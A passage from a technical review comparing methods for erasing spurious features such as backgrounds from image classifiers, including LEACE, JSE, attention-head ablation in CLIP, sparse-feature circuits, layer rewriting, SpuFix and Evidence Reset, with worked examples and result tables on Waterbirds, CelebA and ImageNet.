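2. Train a small nonlinear network to predict the attribute and compute, for each image, the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
3. Find the most similar unedited representations, and keep only the part of that direction along which they vary.
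4. Reduce the representation's component along the remaining direction, moving at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds, retraining the small network every eight rounds.

Step 3 is meant to keep the edited representation close to those of real images. A variant that skipped it and used a fixed step size covered only 20 attributes in the most-correlated test, with 7.4 points of leakage.

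The comparison somewhat favours the iterative methods, because Avitan and colleagues report each one's best round within the budget, judged on the test images, whereas LEACE produces only one result. MANCE++ also doesn't guarantee erasure, so a different nonlinear classifier might recover more information. It is slower than LEACE too. In a timing test on a language model, MANCE++ took 475 seconds and LEACE took under 4, and each new image requires another search for neighbours. The experiment didn't test whether a hair-colour classifier would use the information that LEACE leaves behind.

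### When bird and background share a direction

A projection that removes the background leaves the bird intact only if the network encodes the two in different values or directions. Otherwise the features are entangled, and erasing one damages the other.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, looked for entanglement in Waterbirds. They used a mask of the bird in every training image to measure whether each of the 2,048 values in a pretrained ResNet-50's representation depended more on the bird's pixels or on the background's. They kept the 100 values that depended most on the bird and fitted a new linear classifier to them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.7%. A classifier fitted to all the values, but on images with balanced backgrounds, reached 82.9%, so dropping values closed only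 a third of the gap, even with the masks. With DINOv2, another pretrained network, dropping values made the results worse.

Darbinyan and colleagues then trained a linear autoencoder that splits the representation into three parts, one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and a remainder, and rebuilds the original from them. They repeated images from the small groups so that all four groups counted equally, and penalised any statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part. A classifier fitted to the bird part reached 78.7% accuracy in the worst group. Keeping only the 20 directions in which that part varied most raised this to 81.7%, close to the balanced result. The entanglement in this network was therefore mostly linear, and a change of axes undid it. Finding those axes required labels for both the bird and the background.

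A further problem is that a direction fitted to the background labels alone can tilt towards the bird. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows mathematically that this can happen even under ideal conditions, where separate values hold the bird and the background, and the background values alone predict the background perfectly. The direction can tilt because the classifier maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest images.

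In the same two-value representation, suppose the images nearest the boundary are aligned, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the conflicting images have more obvious backgrounds, at (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The correct direction, (0, 1), has a margin of 1. The tilted direction, (0.6, 0.8), has a margin of 1.4, because the aligned images lie 1.4 from its boundary and the conflicting ones 1.8. The fitting procedure therefore selects the tilted direction, even though the correct one classifies every image correctly.

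Kumar and colleagues prove that in this case INLP's first projection either mixes the two features or damages the core feature alone, and that later projections can't repair this. Each further projection also shrinks the representation, and repeated projections can reduce it to zero.

They tested these predictions on text, using "clean" classifiers. Each was trained on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the concept could not help predict the label, and a good removal method should have left the classifier unchanged. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced the clean classifier to random guessing whenever the data used for the removal contained any correlation between concept and label. Stopping the removal when accuracy began to fall did not solve the problem. In a synthetic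 task with a correlation of 0.8, changing the concept in the input at that point moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

These experiments used repeated projections on language models, so they don't show how much damage a single P-ClArC projection does to an image classifier. But the mixing occurs at the first projection, which is the only one P-ClArC makes. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on counterfactual examples as a possible alternative, which for photographs means editing the image.

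LEACE fits no classifier, so the margin argument does not apply to it. It runs into trouble for another reason. Suppose the two-value data contain equally many waterbirds and landbirds, and 90% of the images are aligned. Most birds over water are then waterbirds, so the average representation is (0.8, 1) for water images and (−0.8, −1) for land images. LEACE has to make these averages equal. Applying the formula to an image with bird value *c* and background value *b* gives

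*h*′ = (*c* − 0.8*b*, 0)

The background value is gone, but the bird value now contains the background with its sign reversed. A waterbird on land gets 1.8 and a waterbird on water only 0.2, so a little noise could push the latter across the boundary at zero. The guarantee makes this unavoidable, because a linear classifier could have used an unchanged bird value to predict the background with 90% accuracy.

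The guarantee also holds only for data with the same mix of groups as the data used to fit LEACE. On balanced data, *c* − 0.8*b* is correlated with the background again, so a linear classifier can recover it. Holstege and colleagues found in simulated data that, after LEACE, a linear regression on uncorrelated test data could still partly reconstruct the spurious feature. Fitting LEACE on balanced data avoids the problem, because the averages then differ only in the background value.

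### Estimating the core and spurious directions together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method that Holstege and colleagues propose, uses the labels for the bird to protect the core feature. It works as follows:

1. Fit two linear classifiers together, one for the background and one for the bird, and force their directions to be at right angles.
2. Project out the bird direction and fit both again, until no remaining direction predicts the bird better than chance and better than it predicts the background.
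3. Take the background direction that remains. Accept it only if it predicts the background better than chance and better than it predicts the bird.
4. Remove it from the original representation and start again, until no further direction passes the test.
5. Fit a new final layer to the result.

They tested this on a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on skewed versions of Waterbirds. The table shows test accuracy when 90% of the training images were aligned. All three rows use a newly fitted final layer, so the differences come from the erasure.

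| Erasure | Two aligned groups | Two conflicting groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

LEACE reversed the fault, as the calculation above predicts, so the model now did worst on birds in front of their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was lower than with no erasure. When the training backgrounds were balanced, all three versions scored between 87% and 88% in the worst group, which supports the view that the correlation causes the damage.

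On CelebA hair colour, with the same 90% skew, worst-group accuracy was 55.3% without erasure, 59.6% with LEACE and 74.4% with JSE. JSE still fell short of the 81% it reached on balanced data. Holstege and colleagues suspect that a strong correlation makes the two directions harder to estimate from a limited number of images.

JSE also assumes that the core and spurious directions are at right angles. In simulated data with the directions 75 degrees apart, it removed a little of the core feature and left a little of the spurious one, but still did better than the other erasure methods. On text, JSE was the only method that left a clean language model's accuracy intact, which is the test that Kumar and colleagues recommend. But in the main MultiNLI experiment, with a 90% skew, accuracy in the worst group was 67.6% with LEACE and 63.4% with JSE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training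 the language model had made the two concepts overlap.

The reply to the entanglement objection is therefore convincing for these two image datasets. But JSE needs both labels for every image it is fitted on, and anyone who has those labels could also use them to rebalance the data and retrain the final layer.

### The same formula applied to pixels

LEACE can also edit images directly, because an image's pixel values form a vector. Holstege and colleagues applied erasure methods to the pixels of small greyscale CelebA faces in which smiling and glasses were correlated. JSE mainly changed pixels around the mouth, while the other methods changed pixels around both the mouth and the glasses.

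Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, erased information about the class label, rather than a spurious feature, from three collections of small images and trained new networks on the edited images. They wanted to find out how much networks depend on simple statistics when they learn. Their results show how erasure affects images and learning, but they didn't test how well it would repair a pretrained classifier.

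LEACE gives all classes the same average image. An example image of a ship remained easy to recognise after this change. Quadratic LEACE (QLEACE) also gives all classes the same covariances, so no classifier based on squares and products of pixel values can tell them apart. This made the ship much harder to recognise. ALF-QLEACE, an approximate version that applies the same projection to every image and removes only part of the quadratic information, also made the ship much harder to recognise.

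Quirke and Belrose measured learning speed as the area under the curve of a network's loss on held-out images plotted against the amount of training data. A larger area means slower learning. The table gives the areas for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, whose pixel values they first put on a common scale.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
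| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (modern transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning in every network, although the difference for ConvNeXt is no larger than the variation between runs. It did not prevent learning, because a deep network is a nonlinear classifier and the ship was still visible. The guarantee is therefore useful just before the final layer but weak at the pixels, because the entire network comes after them. Erasing the background label from a photograph in this way might leave the forest visible.

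Quadratic erasure was less predictable. On images without the rescaling, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it includes LEACE as its first step. QLEACE backfired, in Quirke and Belrose's term, on the two modern networks. They learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped suddenly and ended up lower than on unedited images.

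They attribute this to QLEACE applying a different transformation to each class, which a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise. A grey box that covers only the visible watermarks fails for the same reason. LEACE avoids this problem by applying the same transformation to every image. Using QLEACE against a spurious background would also require knowing the background of each new image to choose the right transformation.

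## The case for switching off or rewriting parts of the network

Projecting out a direction changes every feature that overlaps with it. A more selective approach is to find the parts of the network that respond to the spurious feature and change only those. If one part responds to forest and another to the shape of a bird, switching off the first should leave the second unchanged.

The argument is easiest to state for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches. In each layer, units called attention heads collect information from the patches and add it to a running total. The final representation is the sum of everything the heads and the other parts of the network add, so a linear score computed from it is also a sum, including one term for each head.

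Suppose a positive score means "waterbird". For the gull in front of the bamboo forest, a head that responds to the bird contributes +1.0, a head that responds to the background contributes −1.5, and everything else adds +0.1. The total is −0.4, so the model misclassifies the gull. If the team replaces the background head's term with its average over all images, say 0, and leaves the other terms the same, the total becomes +1.1.

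Most of this research uses CLIP, which turns both images and phrases into vectors that can be compared. As a zero-shot classifier, CLIP gives an image the label whose phrase, such as "a photo of a waterbird", has the vector most similar to the image's. This requires no training on the task, so CLIP's reliance on backgrounds comes from its original training data, not from Waterbirds.

### Attention heads

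Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, propose a method called Locate-Then-Correct. It uses the conflicting images, because when the model gets one of these wrong, the background has probably outweighed the bird. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the conflicting images in a labelled validation set into those the model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. For each image, compute how much each head favours one label over the other, and note the head with the largest contribution.
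3. Mark a head as spurious if it dominates clearly more often in the wrong images than in the correct ones. Mark it as a class head if the reverse holds.
4. Replace the output of each spurious head with its average over the dataset.
5. Ask a language model, GPT-4o, for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Turn each difference into a direction using CLIP's text vectors, and double each class head's component along it.

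The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of CLIP. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number after each letter is the patch width in pixels.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Switch off spurious heads (step 4) | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Amplify class heads (step 5) | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
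| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

The choice of heads matters, since the same operations on random heads did harm. Amplifying the language model's directions in the whole representation, without choosing heads, lowered worst-group accuracy on two of the models and barely changed it on the third.

But most of the improvement comes from amplifying the class heads rather than removing the spurious one. On ViT-L/14, switching off the spurious head alone gives 7 of the 30 points, while amplifying the two class heads gives 28. The amplified directions may also contain the spurious feature. GPT-4o was supposed to list true differences between the birds, but the example output Yeo and colleagues give is "water background" against "land background".

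The method also did little on a harder task, CounterAnimal, in which the model has to choose among 1,000 labels for photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds. Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points there, using the spurious heads found on Waterbirds.

### Directions inside a head

A head can write several kinds of information, so switching off all of it may remove too much. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divide each head into smaller parts with a method called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). Each head multiplies the information it collects by a fixed matrix *W*. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes this matrix as a sum:

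*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the input along one direction, *u*, and writes to the running total along another, *v*, with strength *σ*. Setting one *σ* to zero stops the head from writing along that *v* for every image and leaves the head's other terms unchanged. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 terms, for a total of 4,096 in the four layers that Gentile and colleagues analysed.

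SITH needs no images at any stage. It finds the terms that concern backgrounds by describing each *v* in words. It searches a large list of concepts for the phrase whose CLIP vector best matches *v*, then adds phrases that account for what is left of *v* and resemble those already chosen. For example, it describes one *v* with "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". A language model then selects the descriptions that concern backgrounds, and SITH sets the corresponding terms to zero.

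On Waterbirds, this raised a zero-shot ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6% and its overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of random terms slightly lowered both. SITH amplifies nothing in this test, unlike Locate-Then-Correct, so its improvement is better evidence that removal works.

Dividing the heads brought a smaller gain. Gentile and colleagues also tested TextSpan, an earlier method in which a person reads a description of each head and chooses which whole heads to switch off. TextSpan reached 68.0% in the worst group and 81.8% overall. The finer edit scored 2.6 points higher in the worst group and 0.9 points higher overall.

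### Sparse features and circuits

A team can also rewrite the network's representation as a combination of features from a large set, only a few of which are active in any one image, instead of using the network's own parts. SpLiCE, an early method of this kind, approximates CLIP's image vector as a sum of a few word vectors with positive weights. A person then deletes words such as "bamboo" and "forest" from the sum.

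A fixed list of words may not match the concepts the network uses. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that if the word vectors can't express those concepts, some of the image vector is lost whatever weights are chosen. Their method instead learns 50 directions from the image vectors. It finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, then rotates them so that each image has large values on a few directions and values near zero on the rest. It uses text descriptions of birds and backgrounds to help identify the spurious directions, then rebuilds the image vector without them.

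On Waterbirds, rebuilding the vector without the spurious directions raised a zero-shot ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7% and its average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding it from all 50 directions gave 39.0% and 85.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out the spurious ones. On CelebA hair colour, leaving them out raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.2 points compared with using all the directions.

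A sparse autoencoder learns its features too, but usually many more of them. It is a small network trained to turn a representation into a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, and to reconstruct the representation from that list. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) uses one in a method called DIAL. For a spurious attribute such as "male", DIAL multiplies two quantities for each learned feature: how much more active it is in images that CLIP itself judges to show a man, and how closely its direction matches CLIP's text vector for the attribute. It then projects the directions of the features with the largest products out of the image vector.

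DIAL does this only for images that seem affected. It treats CLIP's predictions as provisional labels and flags images that fit badly with the average of their predicted class or with their nearest neighbours. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.5% for ViT-B/32 and from 73.4% to 85.2% for ViT-L/14. Average accuracy also rose, by 1.3 and 5.7 points respectively. The variant DIAL+ gets within 0.1 points of these worst-group results without the spurious feature being specified. It looks for learned features whose removal changes the predicted label, and selects those whose removal does so most often in the flagged images.

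Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply the idea to all layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 together. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process patches separately after the attention heads have exchanged information. The transcoder turns the input of each MLP into sparse features, and predicts the output of each MLP from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

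*z*ˡ = *φ*(*E*ˡ*x*ˡ) and *ŷ*ˡ = *D*¹→ˡ*z*¹ + … + *D*ˡ→ˡ*z*ˡ

Here *x*ˡ is the input to the MLP in layer *l*, *z*ˡ its sparse features and *ŷ*ˡ the predicted output. *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *φ* sets most features to zero. The features that influence a prediction, and the connections between them, form a circuit. To remove the background from a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's final representation, Chen and colleagues proceed as follows:

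1. Extract one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from training images with land backgrounds.
2. Assume that features in both circuits describe birds, and keep them.
3. Set every feature that appears in only one circuit to its average value.

Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with the same selection rule reached 53%, and SpLiCE with hand-chosen words reached 60%.

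These figures are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues report only two groups, both on land. Accuracy on landbirds fell from 98% to 95%. An edit that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would produce the same pattern, and only the result for landbirds on water, which they don't report, could rule this out. Switching off random features moved accuracy in the opposite direction, to 100% for landbirds and 22% for waterbirds.

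Step 2 also depends on which images are used. In skewed data, most birds in front of water are waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit, and the method would remove it along with the water features.

### Rewriting a layer

Switching off part of the network works if nothing has to replace it. Rewriting makes the network treat one thing as if it were another. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) adapted this method from work on image generators. They treat a layer as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. The key, *k*, is the vector that enters the layer at one location in the image, and the value, *v* = *Wk*, is the vector that leaves it.

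Their example of a spurious feature is a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. Attached to a teapot, it makes CLIP classify the teapot as an iPod. The repair uses one pair of images:

1. Take a photograph of the teapot with the label, and make a copy in which a blank patch covers the text.
2. Run the first image up to the chosen layer and record the key *k*\* at the location of the text.
3. Run the copy through that layer and record the value *v*\* at the same location.
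4. Change the layer's weights so that *k*\* produces *v*\*.

For a single key, the new weights have the form

*W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

where *C* is the sum of *kk*ᵀ over keys from ordinary images, and an optimiser finds the vector *Λ*. The output for any other key *k* then changes by *Λ* times the number *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*. This number is zero for keys unrelated to the text, so the edit leaves them alone. It is large for similar keys, so the edit also affects the same text on other objects.

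The edit corrected every error that the "iPod" label caused in the test. Further training on the same image also corrected many errors, but it was less reliable and harmed the model's performance elsewhere.

In a second test, Santurkar and colleagues edited an ImageNet classifier to treat snow on a road as ordinary road, using one altered picture of a police van. The edit improved recognition of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on 246 ordinary ImageNet test images that contained snow. It fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a difference of three images. They warn that such an edit would be inappropriate if snow were essential for recognising a class.

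This kind of representation edit depends on an image edit, because someone has to produce a picture without the spurious feature to supply *v*\*. One or a few such pictures are enough, and the model can then process new images without anyone editing them.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and comparing validation results. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) choose it by gradually changing the image with the spurious feature into the clean one and measuring how much each value in a layer contributes to the change in the model's output. The contributions in each layer add up to the same total, so layers can be compared. The method weights the contributions by the direction in which the edit would change that layer, *C*⁻¹*k*\*, and rewrites the layer with the highest result. It then repeats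 the calculation, and stops when the outputs for the two images are close enough or overall accuracy has dropped too far.

To test this, Yang and colleagues added a pattern to some training images of one class. The table gives accuracy on test images of that class without and with the pattern. A repaired model should do equally well on both.

| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10: without, with | ImageNet: without, with |
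|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.4%, 100.0% | 81.3%, 91.7% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 16.9%, 17.1% | 8.3%, 10.9% |
| Rewrite the final layer | 1 | 96.7%, 98.9% | 81.3%, 87.5% |
| Rewrite the chosen layer | 1 | 94.3%, 96.2% | 81.7%, 85.8% |
| Rewrite the chosen layer | 20 | 94.3%, 94.4% | 81.3%, 83.3% |

P-ClArC closed most of the gap, but it did so by badly damaging the model's ability to recognise the class that contained the pattern. The pattern appeared in only that class, so the direction fitted to the pattern probably captured the class as well. Rewriting avoided this damage. Choosing which layer to rewrite helped less than the rewriting itself. With one clean image, choosing the layer reduced the gap from 2.2 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 6.3 to 4.2 on ImageNet.

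The method also worked on skin-lesion photographs from ISIC, where some benign lesions have coloured patches beside them. Yang and colleagues covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Editing the model with 10 such images cut the gap from 26 points to 1.5 and raised overall accuracy from 79% to 80%. All these features have clear outlines, which makes clean copies easy to produce. A feature without a clear outline, such as a hospital's stain, would be a harder test of the method.

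### Removing a component from one class score

SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues designed for ImageNet, works at the scale of 1,000 classes. It starts from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in which they found the hummingbird's feeder and 321 other spurious features. The final layer multiplies each value in the representation by a weight for the class and adds up the products. For one class at a time, SpuFix takes these products for all training images and finds the directions in which they vary most. The class score is then a constant plus one contribution per direction:

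score = constant + *α*₁ + *α*₂ + …

For "hummingbird", one of these directions varies with the presence of a feeder. The team identified such components as follows:

1. Take the 128 components that vary most within the class.
2. For each, start from a plain grey image and change it to make *α* as large as possible. The result is a picture of what the component responds to.
3. Keep the ten components whose pictures the model most confidently assigns to the class.
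4. Show a person these pictures, the five training images with the highest *α*, and maps of the regions that matter. The person marks a component as spurious if all three point to something other than the class object.

Step 2 needs a model trained against adversarial perturbations, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The first labeller marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and removed 15.

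For each spurious component, SpuFix then subtracts max(*α*, 0) from the class score. If the feeder adds 4.7 to the score for "hummingbird", SpuFix subtracts 4.7. If the component's contribution is negative, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged. The score for "bee" doesn't change in either case, and no part of the network needs retraining.

Other ImageNet classifiers have different representations, so SpuFix looks for the direction in the new model that correlates most strongly with the original *α* across the class's training images. This requires no further labelling.

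To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 images for each of 100 spurious features, none of which contain the class object. They report how well the class score separates these images from real images of the class, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance.

| Model | Separation before | After | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
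| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The largest improvement is in the model that supplied the components, but it may be somewhat inflated because the test images came from those with the highest *α*, the quantity that SpuFix subtracts. In the other models the improvement is small, but accuracy barely drops.

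### Why the Waterbirds results don't form a ranking

The table shows the Waterbirds results before and after each edit. SpuFix and the two rewriting methods are missing because their main tests used other data.

| Method | Backbone | Classifier | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate-Then-Correct | ViT-B/16 | zero-shot | 49.7% → 73.3% | 72.1% → 74.6% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | ViT-L/14 | zero-shot | 44.5% → 74.6% | 72.3% → 84.1% |
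| Locate-Then-Correct | ViT-H/14 | zero-shot | 50.3% → 71.3% | 69.5% → 74.9% |
| SITH | ViT-L/14 | zero-shot | 47.9% → 70.6% | 73.5% → 82.7% |
| 50 learned directions | ViT-B/32 | zero-shot | 38.1% → 60.7% | 84.8% → 89.6% |
| Transcoder circuits | ViT-B/32 | linear, trained | 48% → 71% | not reported |
| SpLiCE | ViT-B/32 | linear, trained | 48% → 60% | not reported |
| Sparse autoencoder | ViT-B/32 | linear, trained | 48% → 53% | not reported |

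Comparisons are reliable only within one paper, because the starting classifier can differ between papers. A linear classifier trained on Waterbirds has learned the dataset's skew, so it starts with different faults from a zero-shot classifier, which was not trained on the Waterbirds labels.

Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the backbone is the same. Locate-Then-Correct and SITH both use an openly released CLIP ViT-L/14, but their unedited models differ by 3.4 points in worst-group accuracy. TextSpan reaches 61.8% in the tests by Yeo and colleagues and 68.0% in those by Gentile and colleagues. That 6.2-point gap is larger than the difference between the scores for Locate-Then-Correct and SITH. The papers may also weight the groups differently when they compute average accuracy.

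### Does the spurious feature sit in one place?

All these edits assume that the spurious feature occupies parts of the network that do little else, and that someone can identify those parts. The random controls support the weaker claim that some parts matter much more than others.

Identifying which heads to edit can fail badly. When Yeo and colleagues searched for heads using all images instead of only the conflicting ones, the method misidentified spurious heads as class heads in ViT-B/16 and amplified them. Worst-group accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 49.7% for the unedited model. The larger models were less sensitive to this change. They also performed better when CLIP predicted the background labels, with worst-group accuracy of 75.5% for ViT-L/14 and 73.7% for ViT-H/14, compared with 61.8% for ViT-B/16.

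Using a language model avoids the need for labelled images, but the model has to recognise the feature as spurious. Yeo and colleagues tested RoboShot, an earlier method that uses a language model to name misleading features, on pictures of people at work, where CLIP's accuracy depends on gender. RoboShot increased the average bias in all three models tested. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards kept the language model from naming gender as a source of error. SITH gives the language model an easier task, judging whether a given description concerns backgrounds, but even 50 phrases do not fully describe some directions.

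People can judge from pictures whether a feature is spurious, as they did for SpuFix, though they may disagree. Chen and colleagues instead use a transcoder to search automatically for features that strongly influence a class but rarely appear with it. Their search found the bird feeder for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", both already on the SpuFix list.

Identifying a part correctly doesn't help if it serves several purposes. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50's last representation has only 2,048 values for 1,000 classes. In an earlier study of single values, people labelled some values as core for one class and spurious for another. Switching off such a value would repair one class and damage the other. SpuFix avoids this by changing one class score at a time, but this method works only at the final layer, where each class has its own weights. In ViT-B/16, one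 head in a late layer contributed heavily to both correct and wrong decisions about the conflicting images, so it isn't clear whether to keep it or switch it off. SITH can divide such a head if the two uses lie in different directions.

The feature may also be in more places than any one method examines. Locate-Then-Correct and SITH change only attention heads, while the transcoder mainly captures the MLPs. Both kinds of edit improved results for waterbirds on land or for the worst group, which suggests that neither the attention heads nor the MLPs hold all the information about the background.

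Yeo and colleagues found direct evidence of this by asking CLIP to name the background instead of the bird. A different head mattered most for this task, and switching off the heads they had originally marked as spurious reduced accuracy much less than switching off the heads identified for backgrounds. They conclude that the original heads link the background to the kind of bird, while other heads recognise the background itself. For gender and occupation, however, the two sets of heads were the same.

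For a fixed classifier, cutting the link may be enough, and it keeps information that another task might need. But the representation still encodes the forest, so a new classifier trained on it with skewed data could learn to use the forest again.

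## Tests of both edits on models that are not retrained

When the classifier stays fixed, any improvement has to come from the edit or from something added around the classifier. Two papers from 2026 test both kinds of edit on the same fixed models. Wang and Lu know exactly where the spurious feature is, while Achara and colleagues have to estimate its location. Editing the representation works better than editing the image in most of their tests, but neither paper compares the two edits under equal conditions.

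### How deep a local edit still works

Wang and Lu begin with pairs of images. On Waterbirds, the second image of each pair, the reference, shows the same bird on a background of the opposite kind. They run both images through the classifier up to a chosen layer, which gives *h*⁺ for the original and *h*⁻ for the reference. With *M* equal to 1 at the background's locations and 0 elsewhere, they form

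*h*′ = (1 − *M*) ⊙ *h*⁺ + *M* ⊙ *h*⁻

and run the remaining layers on the result. The bird's locations keep their original values, and the background's locations get the values from the reference. They repeat this separately at every layer and calculate two scores:

- Locality is the share of the total difference between *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ that lies at the background's locations.
- Withdrawability is the share of the background's effect on the output that the replacement undoes.

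Suppose the gull's score for "landbird" is 4 with the forest background and 1 in the reference image. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 1.3, withdrawability at that layer is (4 − 1.3) / (4 − 1) = 0.9. If a replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 3.7, withdrawability is 0.1.

Locality usually falls first, as information about the background spreads to other locations. Replacing the original locations still undoes most of the background's effect at this stage, but in later layers withdrawability falls too. Wang and Lu call this drop in withdrawability "evidence lock-in" and say it starts at the first of three consecutive layers where withdrawability is 0.2 or less. In the table, depth runs from 0 for the first layer they tested to 1 for the last.

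| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth | Middle half of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.50–0.65 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.57–0.75 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.54–0.71 |

These figures cover only pairs in which changing the spurious feature lowered the score of the predicted label by at least 0.5, about half of the usable pairs. Neither replacing random regions of the same size nor swapping in another background of the same kind produced the same pattern. Enlarging the replaced region moved lock-in to later layers but did not prevent it. The exact depth of lock-in also depends on the reference image. When Wang and Lu made the references a second way, the depth for the same image typically shifted by 0.11.

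Part of this result follows from the design of the networks. A vision transformer has an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from all the patches and supplies the label. The replacement never changes the class token, so a replacement at the last layer can't affect the output. In a ResNet-50, each location responds to a larger part of the image in deeper layers, so the locations over the bird also pick up information about the forest.

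Lock-in limits only edits confined to one region. Replacing the representation at every location in a layer, along with the class token, would reproduce the reference output exactly at any depth. Methods such as P-ClArC and LEACE, which change the whole representation, can therefore still work after lock-in.

The experiment also gives a baseline for comparing the two edits. Replacing the background at the pixels is the same as editing the image, and its withdrawability is 1 by definition. Making the same replacement deeper in the network eventually removes less of the background's effect. So if an internal edit gives higher accuracy than the image edit, the gain must come from something other than higher withdrawability.

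### A trained internal repair against an edited image

Wang and Lu call their repair Evidence Reset. It needs no reference image at test time, only the photograph and a mask of the spurious feature:

1. A small selector network looks at the image and the mask and picks a layer, or decides to leave the image alone.
2. The fixed classifier runs up to that layer.
3. The method blanks the representation at the masked locations, and a second small network fills them in from the surrounding ones.
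4. The rest of the classifier runs on the result.

Step 3 is a form of inpainting applied to the representation instead of the pixels. Wang and Lu train the selector using the layer before lock-in with the highest value of (1 − locality) × withdrawability. They train the second network to reproduce the classifier's representation and output for the reference image, and to predict the true label.

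The table gives average, worst-group and aligned accuracy, each averaged over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The fixed-layer reset uses the same kind of trained network but always edits the same layer, chosen on validation data.

| Edit | Waterbirds: average | Worst group | Aligned | UrbanCars: average | Worst group | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 75.8% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
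| Image-level removal | 94.1% | 85.7% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Fixed-layer reset | 96.0% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3% | 93.8% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

Both edits help the worst group considerably. Evidence Reset helps more, by 8.1 points on Waterbirds and 13.5 on UrbanCars. It lowers aligned accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with 5 to 8 for the image edit. The Waterbirds averages probably weight each group by its share of the skewed training data, in which case they mostly reflect aligned accuracy.

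Wang and Lu list both a mask and an edited image among the image-level method's inputs at test time, while Evidence Reset gets only the mask. But Evidence Reset has 2 to 5 million trained weights of its own, fitted to pairs of images and their true labels, whereas the fixed classifier was never adapted to edited images. Evidence Reset can also leave an image unchanged, which protects images the classifier already handles well.

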